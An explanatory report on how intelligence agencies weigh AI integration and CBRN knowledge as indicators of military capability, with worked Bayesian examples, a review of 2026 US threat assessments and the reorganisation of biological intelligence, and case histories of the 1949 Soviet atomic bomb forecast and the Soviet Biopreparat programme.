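# AI integration and CBRN knowledge as indicators of military capability in intelligence assessment

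## Capability indicators in defence intelligence: what they are and how they are weighed

Defence intelligence examines what other countries' armed forces can do and what their leaders may do with them. Analysts assess capability and intent separately. A capability is the power to carry out a given military task, such as finding and sinking a ship far out at sea. Intent is what a state's leaders mean to do. Analysts can seldom observe either directly, so they work from indicators. A capability indicator is an observable fact that makes it more or less likely that a state can carry out a given military task. Examples include a new test range, a purchase order and a change in what a military academy teaches.

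The two most important indicators for this report are AI integration and CBRN knowledge. AI integration is the use of artificial intelligence in a force's actual weapons, planning, intelligence and logistics, as distinct from research or announcements. CBRN knowledge is the written and practical knowledge needed to make, handle and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Both are difficult to observe from outside. Analysts can count tanks in good photographs, but they cannot count know-how, and a computer that selects targets may be housed in the same kind of building as one that runs a payroll.

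In practice, capability does not always indicate intent. In the Annual Threat Assessment of March 2026, a public report that American agencies must give Congress each year, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) judged that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) was probably making "steady but uneven progress" on the capabilities it would use to seize Taiwan, but that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027. On Iran, the agencies wrote that before the war of early 2026 the country had developed space-launch vehicles from which it could build a usable intercontinental missile by 2035, "should Tehran decide to do so." The launch vehicles are evidence of capability, but photographs of them cannot establish whether Tehran intends to build the missile.

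Analysts who have little evidence about intent tend to rely on capability alone. There is a decent argument for this, since a government can change its mind in a week but a weapons programme takes years. However, the practice is known to exaggerate threats. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) describes how American assessments of bioterrorism drifted towards worst cases because they started from what technology allows and gave little thought to what actual adversaries had or wanted. The director of the National Counterproliferation Center, then the intelligence community's office for weapons of mass destruction, had warned in 2006 testimony that focusing on technology alone can lead people to "nightmare scenarios that are not grounded in reality."

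### Who collects the evidence

Most large states have a defence intelligence agency that answers to the defence ministry, such as the Defense Intelligence Agency in the United States or Defence Intelligence in Britain. These agencies share the work with civilian services that run agents, agencies that intercept communications or analyse satellite images and, on nuclear matters, government laboratories. The US intelligence community has 18 members, including the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the others.

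Evidence for capability indicators comes from people (agents, defectors, travelling scientists), intercepted messages, imagery, open sources such as journals and tenders, and physical samples such as soil, air filters or fragments of a spent shell. All of it can mislead. A defector may exaggerate to get a visa. Officers on an intercepted line may believe something false about their own side's weapons. An overhead photograph shows a building's roof but not what is inside. Open sources contain what a government released or failed to withhold. Samples are the hardest evidence to dispute, but they usually become available only after somebody has made or used the weapon.

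### The stages of a capability

States build a military capability in steps, and most steps leave traces. With AI, the first trace is usually a stated aim in a leader's speech or a published strategy. Research follows, in papers and patents. Purchasing then produces a tender or a contract. A contractor builds a prototype and may show it at an arms fair. After testing, the system is fielded, meaning that trained units put it into regular use. Training continues after fielding, in exercises where crews practise with the system and commanders learn how far to trust it. The last step is effect in combat, meaning whether the system changes the outcome of a fight.

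A CBRN programme first needs knowledge, then materials (such as uranium, precursor chemicals or a strain of bacteria), then production in quantity. It must turn the product into a weapon that still does harm after storage and release, and it needs a means of delivery, such as a bomb or a missile. The armed forces also need a settled doctrine for when and how to use the weapon. Military development does not always follow a fixed order. Many states own missiles long before they have CBRN warheads for them, and armies in a hurry send prototypes to the front.

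Agencies watch the early stages to gain warning time, the interval between the first sign of a weapon and the day an enemy can use it. A new vaccine or air defence system can take years to develop and supply, so a government that learns of a threat only when the enemy fields it may have no defence ready. The interval is also shrinking in some places. The U.S. Intelligence Community notes that in Ukraine the two sides now respond to each other's uncrewed weapons with new countermeasures within weeks.

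Early evidence is weak, mostly because the goods and skills at the start of either sequence are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. Possession alone therefore does not show purpose. A fermenter, a steel tank for growing microbes, can make vaccine, animal feed or anthrax. Image-recognition software that sorts parcels can sort vehicles if it is trained on different data. The American agencies concede in the 2026 assessment that dual-use technologies make it harder for them to detect new weapons capabilities and follow their progress. They cite state programmes working on new industrial processes and bioenergy sources that may also help create agents against crops, materials or people. Public procurement data, on which much outside work on the PLA relies, has a related weakness, because a contract shows that a unit wanted something but does not show that the unit uses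 it.

Analysts who need to make a timely assessment have to rely on weak evidence, because stronger evidence comes late. They can still state which stage of a capability's development their evidence belongs to, and avoid treating a finding at one stage as proof of the next. For example, a strategy document is evidence that a military has an aim, but not that it has trained a brigade.

### Written knowledge and learned skill

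Knowledge is the first stage of a CBRN programme and perhaps the hardest to judge, because it takes two forms. Explicit knowledge is what people can write down and pass on in documents, data or software, such as a bread recipe. Tacit knowledge is skill that documents do not fully convey and that people learn by doing and by working with others, such as knowing by touch when the dough is ready.

Kathleen Vogel argued in the Belfer Center's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science* (2014) that American assessments of biotechnology had largely neglected tacit knowledge, the unwritten skill that experiments require. Her main case is a dispute that began in late 2011, after teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air. An expert board advising the US government objected to publishing their methods. The board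 had studied the manuscripts and talked to the two team leaders, but it made no site visits and held no long interviews with the researchers who had done the experiments over several years. It could therefore judge what the papers disclosed, but not how much unwritten skill a terrorist group would need to repeat the work. The board later reversed its position, and the full papers were published. Vogel also found that the intelligence units responsible for life-science threats had not seen the manuscripts or the board's deliberations during the controversy.

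Analysts who overlook tacit knowledge can overestimate or underestimate a state's capability. A state may have all the relevant published research and still fail to make a working weapon. If a state once had a programme, a few ageing specialists may still have the skill after the papers are destroyed, so inspectors who find no documents have not shown that the knowledge is gone.

Soldiers can download an AI model in an afternoon, but a headquarters staff needs exercises, and probably a few mistakes, to learn when to overrule it. The German Marshall Fund's *Biological Intelligence in the AI Era* notes that a model's high benchmark score under controlled conditions may not carry over to practical work in biology.

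### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Evidence can fit a theory perfectly and still be worthless, if it fits the rival theory just as well. What counts is its diagnostic value: how much more likely the evidence is if one explanation is true than if its rival is true. Probability theory has an exact rule for this, a form of Bayes' theorem:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The analyst's odds are called prior odds before the evidence comes in and posterior odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio expresses the evidence's diagnostic value as a number. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the explanation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the explanation is false.

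In an invented case, an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a country has a secret biological weapons programme, and the country then buys several large fermenters. A country with a programme would very probably buy them (0.9), but a country with a growing drug industry and no programme might well buy them too (0.6). The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.375. The probability therefore rises only from 20% to about 27% (0.375 / 1.375), even though the purchase looks sinister.

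Suppose instead that a well-placed defector describes the programme. Such an account would be uncommon even if the programme existed (0.3), but much rarer if it did not (0.02). The likelihood ratio is 15, which raises the odds to 3.75 and the probability to about 79%.

| New evidence (all figures invented) | Probability if there is a programme | Probability if there is none | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes |
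|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country buys fermenters | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
| Country buys no fermenters | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 6% |
| Defector describes a programme | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 | 79% |
| No defector appears | 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 15% |
| Defector's account, where invented stories are common | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 43% |

Finding no fermenter purchases shifts the analyst's estimate far more than finding some, provided the analyst has not missed a sale. The lack of a defector barely changes the estimate. A defector's account is strong evidence almost entirely because the chance of hearing one when there is no programme is put at only 0.02. If people often make up such stories, for money or asylum or to bring on an invasion, the same account leaves the odds near even.

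The rule also shows why analysts should not count one source twice. Suppose two allied services each pass on a report from the same defector. An analyst who treats the reports as separate evidence multiplies the odds by 15 twice, which gives odds of 56.25 and a probability of about 98%. But the defector tells everyone the same story, so once the first report exists, the second would arrive whether or not there is a programme. Given the first report, the second therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 79%. Two defectors who had never met and had no shared source of information could justify the 98%. Analysts can easily mistake one source for two because services hide the names of their sources even from their allies.

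No agency has real numbers this precise. An analyst can research the 0.6 by finding out how many countries without weapons programmes buy such tanks. The 20% is harder to estimate, because there may be no suitable group of past cases to base it on. The rule is still useful, because applying it requires the analyst to ask whether the evidence would have turned up even without a weapons programme.

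### What "probably" means

Agencies rarely publish likelihoods as numbers. They use words instead, and analysts can mean different things by the same words. In 1951 American analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the senior officials behind the estimate, later asked his colleagues, who had all agreed to that wording, what odds they had had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

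American analysts express probability using a scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203, the standard for their written judgements. "Likely" or "probably" means 55 to 80%, "very likely" 80 to 95%, and "almost certainly" 95 to 99%. Britain uses a slightly different scale, in which "likely" means 55 to 75%.

In the 2026 assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community judged that China, North Korea and Russia "probably maintain the knowledge and capability" to produce and use traditional biological pathogens and toxins. On the scale, "probably" leaves a 20 to 45% chance that the judgement is false, though readers tend to forget the qualifier. It is also unclear whether "probably" applies to each country or to all three together. The agencies omitted the word when describing events they believed they had observed. They state that Russian intelligence services have used Novichok nerve agents twice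 since 2018 in assassination attempts, and that Russian forces have used chemicals in thousands of attacks on Ukrainian troops since 2022. By contrast, they judged that China "probably possesses" chemical and biological capabilities that threaten American and allied forces.

Analysts grade their confidence in an estimate separately from the likelihood it gives, as high, moderate or low, based on the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind it. Anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. An analyst with one shaky source inside a closed weapons programme may also give a figure of 50%, but with low confidence, and the next report could change it substantially. The American directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

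### AI in the threat assessments

The agencies went further on AI in 2026 than in earlier years. They wrote that combatants in recent conflicts had already used it "to influence targeting and streamline decisionmaking", and called this a significant shift in modern warfare. This claim concerns the last stages of the sequence, fielding and combat, but the agencies did not name a country, weapon or battle in making it. They called China the most capable competitor and listed its talent pool, data, government funding and foreign partnerships, along with its aim of displacing the United States as world leader in AI by 2030. These are aims and resources for the whole economy. A reader who combines the two passages may wrongly conclude that they report Chinese use of AI in combat.

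Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compares the last three editions of the US intelligence agencies' threat report. In 2024 the agencies described AI as "moving into its industrial age" and wrote mostly about possible uses, such as developing new chemical weapons and materials, producing fake content, and surveillance by authoritarian governments. In 2025 they pointed to Russia's use of AI on the battlefield, chiefly against drones, and to China's national strategy. In 2026 they called AI a "defining technology" and discussed it in their assessment of every adversary.

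Taken as a record of evidence, that shows a steady move from potential to actual use. But the text of such a report changes with the government as well as with events. Defense One notes that AI-made disinformation and election interference, which were prominent in 2024, are almost absent in 2026. Between those years, Republicans and the Trump administration dismantled much of the federal work against misinformation, while the fakes multiplied. The space a report gives to a threat is therefore poor evidence of the threat's growth.

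In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the following two years, which is a narrower claim and easier to check.

### New orders to watch rivals' AI

American agencies now have several instructions to monitor foreign AI. Researchers at IAPS, an AI policy institute, noted that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended monitoring foreign frontier projects, meaning work on the most advanced models. The law firm Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* lists the Department of Energy, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Council among the bodies involved. The plan, as quoted in IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, assumes that America leads and that dangers found in its best models today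 will therefore probably appear in its rivals' models before long. This may well be true of models, since methods spread quickly, but it does not show whether a foreign army has put a model into regular use.

Congress added duties in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) summarises one of them, which requires a Pentagon committee to analyse adversaries' AI developments, among other things, and report by 31 January 2027. The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) also requires the director of national intelligence to draw up a strategy for intelligence on foreign "critical and emerging technologies" and a list of the Chinese companies, universities and other bodies that support the PLA. The provisions for the strategy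 and the list don't mention AI by name, but both presumably cover it.

Further proposals followed in 2026. With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026) includes a request that the Pentagon's annual report on China's military assess progress towards artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June would give the Pentagon's AI office a standing cell to follow Chinese and other rivals' progress on such systems and on advanced AI for military use. Most of these texts emphasise frontier research, which is an early stage, much more than fielding and training.

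In the 2026 act, Congress gave the heads of six intelligence agencies, including the CIA, 270 days to devise metrics for the adoption, integration and operational impact of new technology inside their own organisations. Measuring these later stages in the PLA is likely to be harder, so outside analysts should be modest about their estimates.

### The reorganisation of biological intelligence

Work on biological threats went through a larger upheaval. The National Counterproliferation Center had drawn together intelligence on weapons of mass destruction since 2005, and it became the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, set out to shrink the centre and move its core functions elsewhere in ODNI. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the plan describes the centre as redundant because the National Intelligence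 Council, which writes the community's joint estimates, already followed proliferation. It adds that action on global health lay outside ODNI's core mission and that the change would save about $29 million a year.

Congress went further and ordered the director to terminate the centre within 180 days of the 2026 act, which put the deadline in mid-June 2026. An official inside ODNI was to take over its missions. Six agencies, including the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, also had to name a senior official for biotechnology. ODNI had to count how many people in each agency worked on biological weapons and how many on other biotechnology threats, which suggests that nobody already had the figures. Congress also gave ODNI a year to produce a National Intelligence Estimate, the intelligence community's most formal kind of joint judgement, on China's advances in biotechnology.

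According to Intelligence Online's *Comment le renseignement américain s'attaque au défi des biotechnologies* (2026), US intelligence agencies had begun reorganising by April to keep up with Beijing, while the centre was in its last weeks. In June the Pandora Report (2026), George Mason University's biodefence newsletter, wrote that Gabbard had dismantled the centre, and criticised her silence on Russia's modernisation of its chemical and biological programmes. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reports that the administration, fearing that AI could enable biological attacks, is reviving biosecurity work it had cut.

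Outsiders cannot easily tell whether this weakens warning. Specialists inside the CIA or the Defense Intelligence Agency work closer to the raw reporting. But early evidence on biology tends to be thin and scattered across trade records, journals and the occasional human source, so someone has to combine it, and the law no longer requires a single office to lead that work.

### What errors cost, and the security dilemma

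An agency that overestimates a rival can help cause a needless war, as the 2002 American estimate of Iraq's weapons did, or an arms race, or years of spending on defences against a weapon that does not exist. Underestimating a rival leaves a country open to surprise, with troops who lack the masks or vaccines they need. Montgomery and Yang (2026), in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, think underestimation is the present danger and accuse the agencies of hedging. Their criticism concerns cyber operations, Taiwan and Europe, but they approve of how the agencies handled AI.

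The certainty a government needs depends on what it plans to do. Suppose, with invented figures again, that a vaccine stockpile costs $1 billion and would save $10 billion if the secret programme turned out to be real. The stockpile is then worth buying at any probability above 10%, so the analyst's 27% after the fermenter purchase is enough to justify buying it, but not enough to justify starting a war.

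Estimates also change what they measure, because rivals react. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to make itself safer make other states feel less safe. They arm in response, and all may end up worse off even though none wanted a fight. John Herz named the problem in 1950. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that it is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and states cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Biology fits the second condition closely, because a laboratory that tests vaccines often has to grow the microbe the vaccines are meant to stop. Such a laboratory is about as likely to exist with a weapons programme as without one, and a frightened analyst can interpret it as defensive or offensive.

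In 2026, the U.S. Intelligence Community wrote that improvements that make American satellites safer will pose a security dilemma to competitors and probably push them towards new weapons. It similarly judges that adversary states probably keep offensive chemical and biological weapons programmes partly because they believe that the United States and its allies have such weapons too. On the American account, that belief is mistaken, since the United States gave up its biological weapons programme in 1969 and finished destroying its declared chemical stockpile in 2023.

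Three months after that judgement, on 12 June 2026, ODNI announced that it had uncovered a secret network of 120 American-funded laboratories abroad, 40 of them in Ukraine, and accused them of dangerous research on pathogens. The Pandora Report replied that none of the four slides offered as evidence came from a finished intelligence product, and that two came directly from a Russian disinformation briefing. Ukraine denied the charge, which Russian state media spread eagerly. Russian analysts who suspect the United States of secret biological work can now cite the American director of national intelligence in support.

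## The Soviet atomic bomb of 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 at Semipalatinsk, in what is now north-eastern Kazakhstan. Five days earlier, American analysts had circulated a report giving mid-1953 as the most probable date. They knew that Stalin's scientists were working on a bomb but badly overestimated how long it would take.

### The forecasts

Most of the forecasts came from the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE). Its nuclear analysts were physicists and engineers, many of whom had worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, by the CIA historian Steury (2005), traces their estimates from October 1946, when they had hardly any evidence and called their ten-year projections "at best educated guesswork."

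| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| July 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

Steury remarks that the projections became more precise and less accurate.

Readers of the American estimates had good reason to take 1953 as the real forecast for the first Soviet bomb. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memo to President Truman, gave mid-1950 only as the earliest date by which a bomb was "remotely possible". (American analysts now use "remote" for a chance of 1 to 5%, but they had no such scale then.) The Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee's *Status of the U.S.S.R. Atomic Energy Project* (1949), which six departments and agencies prepared together,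 repeated both dates. According to Burr (2009), a historian at the National Security Archive, the committee made one change, which was that the earliest date changed from mid-1950 to mid-1951 if the Soviets were using only one method to make bomb fuel.

The two dates later gave the CIA a way to defend itself, because the test came nearly four years before mid-1953 but only about ten months before mid-1950. Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the agency's director, told a congressional committee in October 1949 that the error was one of "a few months" and that he didn't think "we were taken by surprise." The chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, then read the mid-1953 date aloud. The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR (Category No. 5)* (1949), written eight days after the hearing, compared the test only with the mid-1950 date.

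### Alert 112

The United States detected the test by sampling the air. In September 1947 Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, had made the Army Air Forces responsible for detecting atomic explosions anywhere in the world. An atomic explosion in the open air throws up fission products, the radioactive fragments of split atoms, and the wind can carry them for thousands of miles. Because air from Soviet Asia tends to drift over the North Pacific, the Air Force fitted filter papers to weather planes that already flew there. Technicians checked the papers with a Geiger counter after the planes landed.

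One of these planes flew from Japan to Alaska on 3 September. Northrup and Rock's 1966 account in the CIA's classified journal gives the first reading as 85 counts a minute, from a filter paper that had spent three hours in the airstream. The threshold for an alert was 50, but it had been 100 until 1 August. The first reading would not have raised an alert under the old threshold, though a second paper from the same plane, which read 153, would have. This was the system's 112th alert, and natural events had caused the other 111. A chart from Friday's briefing, still in the Washington analysis centre, gave 1951 as the earliest date for a Soviet test and 1953 as the most likely.

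In a memo to Truman on 9 September, Hillenkoetter (1949) listed four possible causes: an atomic explosion in Asia, a volcano, windborne gases from the American plutonium plant at Hanford, and an accident at a Soviet atomic plant. Any of the four could explain a high radioactivity count, so the count alone had little diagnostic value. The laboratories then distinguished between them using the proportions of fission products in the samples, which show when the atoms split because the products decay at different rates. A volcano splits no atoms, and a reactor builds up fission products over months, but a bomb makes them all at once. The samples pointed to a single moment in the last days of August, and meteorologists traced the air back to the Soviet Union.

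By 16 September, 92 special flights had brought back more than 500 radioactive samples, and British crews had found debris north of Scotland. Some people still doubted that the Soviets had tested a bomb. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) describes how the defence secretary, Louis Johnson, preferred to believe that a Soviet reactor had blown up. A panel under Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, agreed with the laboratories that it was a bomb, and Truman announced the explosion on 23 September.

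The detection programme had long struggled for funding. Its managers asked for $30 million for the 1949 financial year, which the Pentagon's research board cut to $12 million and then to $6 million. On 16 September, while laboratories were still analysing the debris, the board ordered a stop to further spending, and its chairman reversed the order only after being persuaded. The forecast that the Soviets would have a bomb in 1953 cannot have helped the programme's case. Northrup and Rock quote an intelligence chief who had objected to the 1947 estimate because it would give its readers a false sense of security.

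### How the analysts arrived at 1953

The analysts began with uranium, which they thought they could measure. Prewar geological surveys showed no rich ore in the Soviet Union. The United States and Britain had taken control of the main sources elsewhere and restricted exports of uranium-processing equipment. In June 1947 ORE estimated that the Soviets had 514 tons of uranium oxide on hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in the ground.

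Better evidence was already coming in from Bitterfeld, a chemical works in the Soviet zone of Germany. A source inside the works reported that it was sending 30 tons of distilled calcium a month to the Soviet Union. Distilled calcium is used to produce uranium metal, and the United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. Steury sees no non-nuclear use for so much calcium of such purity. Shipping papers later showed three rail cars of it leaving for a uranium plant near Moscow. The quantity implied output of up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, which would have used up the Soviets' supposed stock in under nine months.

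ORE's analysts followed much of this reasoning. They worked out that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but dismissed the idea because known uranium reserves could not support them. In Bayesian terms, they had evidence with a very high likelihood ratio but treated their prior as certain. The prior deserved much less trust, since it rested on old surveys and the analysts knew that Soviet prospectors were searching for more uranium. By 1946 the Soviets were mining usable ore in the Urals. The ore was poor, but Houghton points out that this only slows refining, which American officials had failed to grasp.

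In a cover note to the July 1949 estimate, a State Department official wrote that reliable intelligence now supported what had been educated guesses. Analysts had definite proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water, which some reactors need. They had "not even low grade rumors" of reactor-grade graphite, the alternative, but did not rule it out. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* notes that the plutonium for the first bomb came from a graphite reactor near Chelyabinsk. Stalin's Soviet Union was so closed that analysts were likely to hear no rumours whether or not the graphite existed, so the lack of rumours should have had little effect on the estimate.

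The analysts also had signs that the Soviets had finished a plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel, which might have suggested that there was fuel to process. The official said the Soviets might instead have built the plant early, before they "had anything to extract," as the Americans had done during the war. By October the CIA had concluded that at least one Soviet reactor must have been running since about October 1948.

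ORE also based its timetable on American experience. In June 1947 it assumed that the Soviets had at best a small pilot reactor, the stage the Americans had reached in December 1942. The Americans had then needed about 31 months to reach their first test. Thirty-one months after June 1947 is January 1950, which ORE called "the absolute lower limit" and treated as a worst case.

That calculation was very nearly right. The first Soviet reactor started up in Moscow on 25 December 1946, about five months before the date ORE counted from. Counting from the correct date would have moved the result from January 1950 to August 1949. The Soviets went from first reactor to first bomb in 32 months, almost exactly the American pace. ORE's mistake was to treat that pace as the fastest conceivable and then assume that a poorer country would be much slower.

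Most people in authority shared the assumption. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, told Congress that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 years. He had listened to executives of the American companies that built his plants, who doubted that Soviet industry could find the skilled workers or make precise enough equipment. Houghton also records a joke of the time, that the Soviets could not smuggle in an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they had yet to perfect the suitcase. Germany's failure to build a bomb and Stalin's persecution of geneticists seemed to confirm that dictatorships were bad at new science.

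Some scientists did get the date right. A group under James Franck wrote in June 1945 that the Soviets would need three or four years. That September, 300 scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb, advised against using the American experience to judge how fast other countries would progress. Many American physicists had studied alongside Soviet colleagues in Europe and knew how good they were. But the scientists giving these warnings were also campaigning for international control of atomic energy, and according to Houghton, officials in Washington disregarded them for that reason.

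Direct reporting might have corrected the picture, but there was little of it. By March 1948 CIA officers in the field thought that no useful scientific information was leaving the Soviet Union. Analysts followed the German scientists whom the Soviets had recruited partly by opening their letters home, which revealed where they worked but not what they had achieved. The 1948 memo to Truman does contain one report from higher up, that in the summer of 1947 "the highest Soviet authority" had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress. This suggested that the project was going slowly, but Stalin's anger was also a reason to expect it to speed up.

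The Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over the American bomb programme, withheld information that the CIA had asked for. Steury found no estimate devoted to the Soviet bomb among the roughly 80 that ORE wrote between 1946 and 1949. ORE was busy with Berlin, Italy and the risk of war in Europe, which it correctly judged to be low.

### What espionage was worth

At the October hearing Senator Edwin Johnson asked why the Soviets would "stumble on to the very best way" without help. Hillenkoetter credited Soviet science. A few months later the physicist Klaus Fuchs confessed to spying for the Soviet Union, and his confession led investigators to others. Fuchs had worked in the theoretical division at Los Alamos with the British team and continued in the British atomic project after the war, so he could tell Soviet scientists which approaches had succeeded. After the test Lavrenti Beria,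 who ran the Soviet project, telephoned an observer who had attended American tests in 1946 and, according to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, shouted, "Did it look like the American one?"

Burr, citing the historian David Holloway, estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. Other writers emphasize the capabilities the Soviets already had. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* describes a study for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. The study examined papers published in 1939 and 1940 and found that Soviet nuclear physics was as advanced as any in the world. The Soviets had begun atomic work at about the same time as the Americans and continued it through most of the war. Houghton accepts that the spies passed on a great deal, but argues that their information could not replace qualified scientists or make up for weak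 industry. He thinks Americans readily accepted espionage as the explanation because it let them keep believing that the Soviet Union was backward.

These views can be reconciled. If Holloway's figure is right, the test would have come between August 1950 and August 1951 without the spies, still about two to three years before mid-1953. On that estimate, espionage accounts for roughly a quarter to a half of the error, and the analysts' views on uranium and Soviet industry account for much of the rest. The figure is an informed guess, since nobody can test how the project would have gone without Fuchs, but it would have to be roughly twice as large to explain the whole error.

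The first country to build a weapon has to find out whether it can work at all, and it funds several routes because it doesn't know which will succeed. A follower with outside knowledge can skip much of this. After Hiroshima everyone knew that a bomb was possible, and the American government published a general account of the project that same month. Spies gave the Soviets details that the government had held back. A follower still has to mine the ore, build the reactors and train people in the tacit skills of running them. The Soviets had real handicaps in this work, but stolen knowledge helped them keep to the American pace.

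In 1945 James Rafferty, a vice president of Union Carbide, which ran one of the American uranium enrichment plants, told a government committee how much espionage could speed up the Soviets. He said they would need at least ten years to build such a plant unaided, but might do it in three if they obtained the secrets by espionage or other means. The first Soviet bomb used plutonium and did not depend on an enrichment plant, but the same reasoning applies. An analyst could have estimated the timetable with and without stolen secrets, and asked how likely it was that secrets had leaked. Instead, the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates held that a lack of good uranium ore cancelled out whatever the Soviets had learned from spies. Steury found that in July 1950, months after Fuchs had confessed, CIA analysts were still denying that espionage had helped.

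### After the surprise

The end of the American monopoly changed policy quickly. In January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead. In April his officials completed NSC 68, a report calling for a huge increase in military spending. Burr names the Soviet test as one of the things that prompted it. He also cites research suggesting that the bomb made Stalin more willing to back North Korea's invasion of the South that June.

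Some estimates now erred in the other direction and overstated Soviet capability. Within two weeks of Truman's announcement, Air Force intelligence judged that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States and return. The Soviets had only a handful of usable bombs by the end of 1951 and did not make them in quantity until 1953. The Air Force had treated evidence of a successful test as evidence of production and delivery capability too.

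Within a week of the announcement, Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained of an "almost total failure of conventional intelligence," by which he meant the reliance on old geological data. The agency broke up its Office of Reports and Estimates at the end of 1950, after the office had also failed to foresee the outbreak of the Korean War.

The affair greatly strengthened technical collection. A re-examination of old recordings revealed faint sound waves that fixed the explosion's place and time, although the research board had earlier refused to fund more acoustic work. In 1949 the Soviets did not know that the Americans could detect a test from so far away. Their spies in the British embassy later told them how it was done. The Air Force still runs the American detection system, but the system can give warning only after an explosion, and a secret biological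 programme need never produce one.

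## The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union worked on biological weapons from 1928 until at least 1992. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling them, and over the next twenty years it built the largest biological weapons programme in history. American officials accused the Soviets of cheating for more than a decade, on much weaker evidence than the air samples that had revealed the atomic test. They were right, but had little idea how big the programme was or how well it worked.

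### Biopreparat

Britain had proposed the Biological Weapons Convention, and the British draft also banned research and provided for inspections. American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the existing Soviet weapons programme at the end of 1971. Soviet diplomats signed the convention the following April.

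The programme's expansion owed a good deal to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist and scientific adviser to the Politburo who wanted money for biology. Soviet biologists were far behind the West in the new field of genetic engineering, and *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how Ovchinnikov won the leadership over. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas is not sure the quotation is genuine, but several former weapons scientists told him that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons.

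The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme behind a large civilian industry that used microbes to make drugs and food supplements. The government set up Biopreparat as an officially civilian organisation, but it took its orders from a directorate of the Ministry of Defence. The defence, agriculture and health ministries also had their own laboratories and plants. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities in all, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight were standby plants, which would start production only if the leadership expected a major war with the United States. Together they could have begun making agents in thousand-ton quantities within a year of the order.

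Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, estimated that the programme employed about 60,000 people, roughly half of them in Biopreparat. A review of *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 history, gives a similar figure of 65,000. The two estimates may not be independent, because the Soviet military's records are still secret and historians have relied heavily on interviews and memoirs, including Alibek's. The higher figure includes support staff, so it is a poor guide to how many people could make a weapon.

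Many of these people probably did not know what their work was for, though nobody seems to have published a reliable count of those who didn't. A junior technician may do much the same work whether the microbes are for a vaccine or a weapon. The programme was also more secret than the nuclear one, and the armed forces did not tell even Biopreparat's managers how they planned to use the weapons.

Scientists who knew about the weapons programme had to attend briefings by the KGB, the security service, where officers told them that the United States had a secret programme too, although President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. But the FBI and the Army had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information about chemical and biological weapons since 1965, and after 1969 they used a double agent to claim that the American programme was continuing in secret. Senior officials in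 Washington learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

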